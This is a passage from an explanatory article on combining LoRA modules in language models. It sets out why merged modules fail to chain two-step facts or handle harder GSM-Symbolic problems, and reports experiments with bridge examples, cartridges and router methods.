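where "new" and "old" are vectors with a one at the position of that answer and zeros elsewhere. Given a question with activations g, the module adds (new − old), multiplied by the overlap (h · g)/(h · h). The overlap is 1 for the module's own question and smaller for others.

For example, the base model has learned that Ana's spouse is Carl and that Carl lives in Florence, so it answers "Florence" when asked for "the residence of the spouse of Ana". One module teaches it that Ana's spouse is Ben, and another changes Ben's residence from Essen to Delft. Together, these two changes make "Delft" the correct answer.

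The overlaps follow from the paper's formula for a very wide layer, if all the words have vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. The two-step question has an overlap of about 0.41 with "the spouse of Ana" and 0.57 with "the residence of Ben". After adding both modules, the scores are:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Florence | 1.00 |
| Delft | 0.57 |
| Ben | 0.41 |
| Carl | −0.41 |
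| Essen | −0.57 |

The model still answers "Florence". The modules have added a blend of their two separate answers, a person and a town, but the question requires applying the second relation to the result of the first.

Doubling the weight of the residence module raises Delft's score to about 1.15, which gives the right answer for Ana but the wrong one for Dora, whose spouse lives in Ghent. Dora's question also has an overlap of 0.57 with "the residence of Ben", because the only word they share is "residence", so Delft again scores 1.15 and beats Ghent. No fixed weight can solve this, because the residence module's contribution doesn't depend on whom Ana or Dora married. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to CAT, Arrow and larger collections, all of which still produce weighted blends.

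The obvious objection is that the model has only one layer. It has no later layer to look up Ben's address after an earlier one has found Ben, so even the base model can only store the answer to each two-step question separately. The theorem shows that adding modules doesn't give such a model a second step. A real language model has dozens of layers, so experiments are needed to find out whether its modules can work in sequence.

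### The two-step experiment

Chen and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They made up 100 chains of a person, a spouse and a place, and wrote 50 phrasings of each kind of question, holding some out for testing. In one version, the people and cities were real but the facts were false, so the models couldn't know them from pretraining. For example, Barack Obama was married to Madonna, who came from Mumbai. One module learned who was married to whom, and the other learned where the spouses lived.

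When each module had learned only its own step, accuracy on the two-step questions stayed below 10% for every model, even with prompts for step-by-step reasoning. This was true for both real and invented names, and with either Arrow or plain averaging.

The researchers then added *bridge* examples about invented people and places to the modules' training data. These included two-step questions with written-out reasoning that identified the spouse, then where the spouse lives, and then gave the answer. The test still used the chains about real names, which appeared in no worked example. The ranges below cover the six models, with Arrow as the router.

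| What the modules learned besides their own step | Two-step accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0–8.8% |
| Both steps and worked two-step examples, in both modules | 73.5–95.1% |
| The same, without the written reasoning | 1.0–11.8% |
| Full bridge, in the spouse module only | 8.8–12.7% |
| Full bridge, in the residence module only | 10.8–35.3% |
| Only the worked two-step examples, in both modules | 40.2–87.3% |
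| Bridge built on other pairs of relations | 43.1–92.2% |

The written reasoning made by far the largest difference, probably because it turns a chained task into a mixture of known tasks. Once the model has written "Madonna", the next question is an ordinary one about where Madonna lives. Arrow can use one module for the first sentence and the other for the second. Plain averaging can't switch between modules, and it reached only 2.0% to 14.7% with the same bridge.

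The last row suggests that the pattern of reasoning matters more than an exact match with the test task. One module's examples were about where someone's spouse studies, and the other's were about where someone's child was born. But each set shared one relation with the test, so together they covered both halves of the chain in two-step questions. The result doesn't show that worked examples on entirely unrelated subjects would be enough.

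Accuracy also depended on familiar names. It ranged from 5.1% to 64.7% when the roles were reversed, with real names in the bridge and invented ones in the test. A larger collection of modules didn't replace the bridge. The researchers trained five modules on single relations and five on two-step combinations without written reasoning, then tested a sixth combination. Arrow's accuracy was at most 21.1%, and usually below 10%.

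Modularity may not be the cause of the failure. Chen and colleagues also trained a single module on both steps, effectively a small monolithic alternative. Its accuracy on two-step questions was between 0% and 10.9%, no better than the combined modules. The comparison isn't exact, because the paper mentions step-by-step prompts only for the combined modules. Still, it suggests that learning two facts doesn't teach a model to chain them, whether it stores them in one module or two.

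Chen and colleagues mainly studied methods that use no data from the new task, so their findings may not extend to methods that do, such as LoraHub. They ran one test with such data, using CAT on an older Llama model. CAT learned its weights from half of the two-step questions and answered 21% of the other half correctly, compared with 3% to 4% for methods without such examples. The target examples helped, but much less than the bridge had helped other models. This fits the theory, because CAT can only change how strongly each module acts in each layer.

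### Harder mathematics problems

The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. *GSM-Symbolic* is a set of school mathematics problems made from templates, with harder versions that add one or two clauses. For example, a problem about a telephone bill might add a new rate after 25 minutes, and then a discount. Chen and colleagues trained one module on the original problems and another on problems with one extra clause, then tested the combined modules on 100 problems with two extra clauses.

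| Base model | Alone | Averaged modules | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (general) | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68% | 34% | 27% |

The combined modules cut the mathematical models' accuracy by half or more. The weak general model solved four or five more problems, which could be chance.

Accuracy fell partly because modules carry over the format of their training data. The mathematical models had learned to solve problems in prose or in code, but the modules' training data contained only prose. The smaller mathematical model wrote code for 12% of the problems before the researchers added the modules and for none afterward. Its calculation errors rose from 29% to 56% of all answers. The change of format can't explain the whole loss, because accuracy fell by more than 20 points and the model had written code for only 12% of the problems.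 It must also have become worse at problems it had been solving in prose.

The researchers then trained modules on reusable code solutions and used a prompt that asked for code. With the smaller mathematical model, the best combination solved 20% of the problems, compared with 18% for the base model with the same prompt. With the larger model, the best combination solved 40%, compared with 47% for the base model. Matching the format therefore removed most of the damage but produced little or no gain.

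The comparison doesn't include each module on its own, so these figures can't separate the harm done by combining the modules from the harm done by each module. The problems also test a longer version of a known task rather than a chain of different skills. This is perhaps more worrying for robustness, since a known task on harder data should be the easier of the two.

Chen and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why CAT succeeded in the earlier test with large numbers. Those problems kept the structure of familiar ones and changed mainly the size of the numbers, whereas the extra clauses in GSM-Symbolic change the calculation. The difference in prompts may matter too, because Prabhakar and colleagues showed the model how to combine its skills. Eight worked examples didn't help in GSM-Symbolic, but they came from the ordinary problems and didn't show how to handle the extra clauses.

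### Training modules to be combined

Later work has found that even a simpler combination can fail. Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (*Where Should a Document Live*, 2026) trained a separate module on each document in a collection, using Qwen3-8B. For each question, the system retrieved the most relevant documents and combined their modules. The answer was always in one document, so the system did not need to chain facts, only to keep the other modules from interfering.

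Averaged LoRA modules did badly on tasks none of them had learned. On questions about company earnings reports, accuracy fell from 34.5% with one retrieved document to 4.9% with three, close to the 2.9% of a model that had seen no documents. On technical support questions, it fell from 57.4% to 23.5%. Neither higher ranks nor more elaborate merging methods helped. One module trained on all the documents scored 13.0% and 40.0% respectively, better than three averaged ones but well below a single module for the right document.

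A different kind of module, the *cartridge*, did combine. It is a trained series of vectors placed before the question, much like the prefix in prefix-tuning, so the system can put several in a row instead of averaging them. On questions about patient records, accuracy rose from 70.8% with one retrieved document to 83.2% with ten. Another method that also lines up compressed documents got worse as the system added more, so keeping the modules side by side is not the whole explanation. Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute the difference to training cartridges in a way that prepares them to work together. However, cartridges lowered the model's scores on unrelated tests by 6% on average.

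Similarly, FlexOlmo's experts combined well only if each had trained next to the frozen public expert, and the bridge examples helped much more when both modules had them. In each case, developers had to prepare the modules for combination while training them. Modules that strangers have published for other purposes usually lack this preparation.

Other recent proposals try to fix the combination afterwards. *LoRA-Mixer*, by Li, Song and colleagues (2025), trains a router on a small amount of extra data. It cites questions that need both mathematics and medicine as motivation, but the gains it highlights are on school mathematics, grammar judgments and science questions, each of which tests one kind of task. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) finds that merged modules conflict mainly in a network's last layers and argues that simply adding modules together is unreliable.

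*Latent Merger* (2026) therefore combines documents before generating a module. One network turns each document into a compact code, a second learns to merge the codes, and the first then generates a LoRA module from the merged code. The evaluation again uses separate questions for each passage, so a good score would show that one module can hold several documents, but not that the model can reason from a fact in one to a fact in another.
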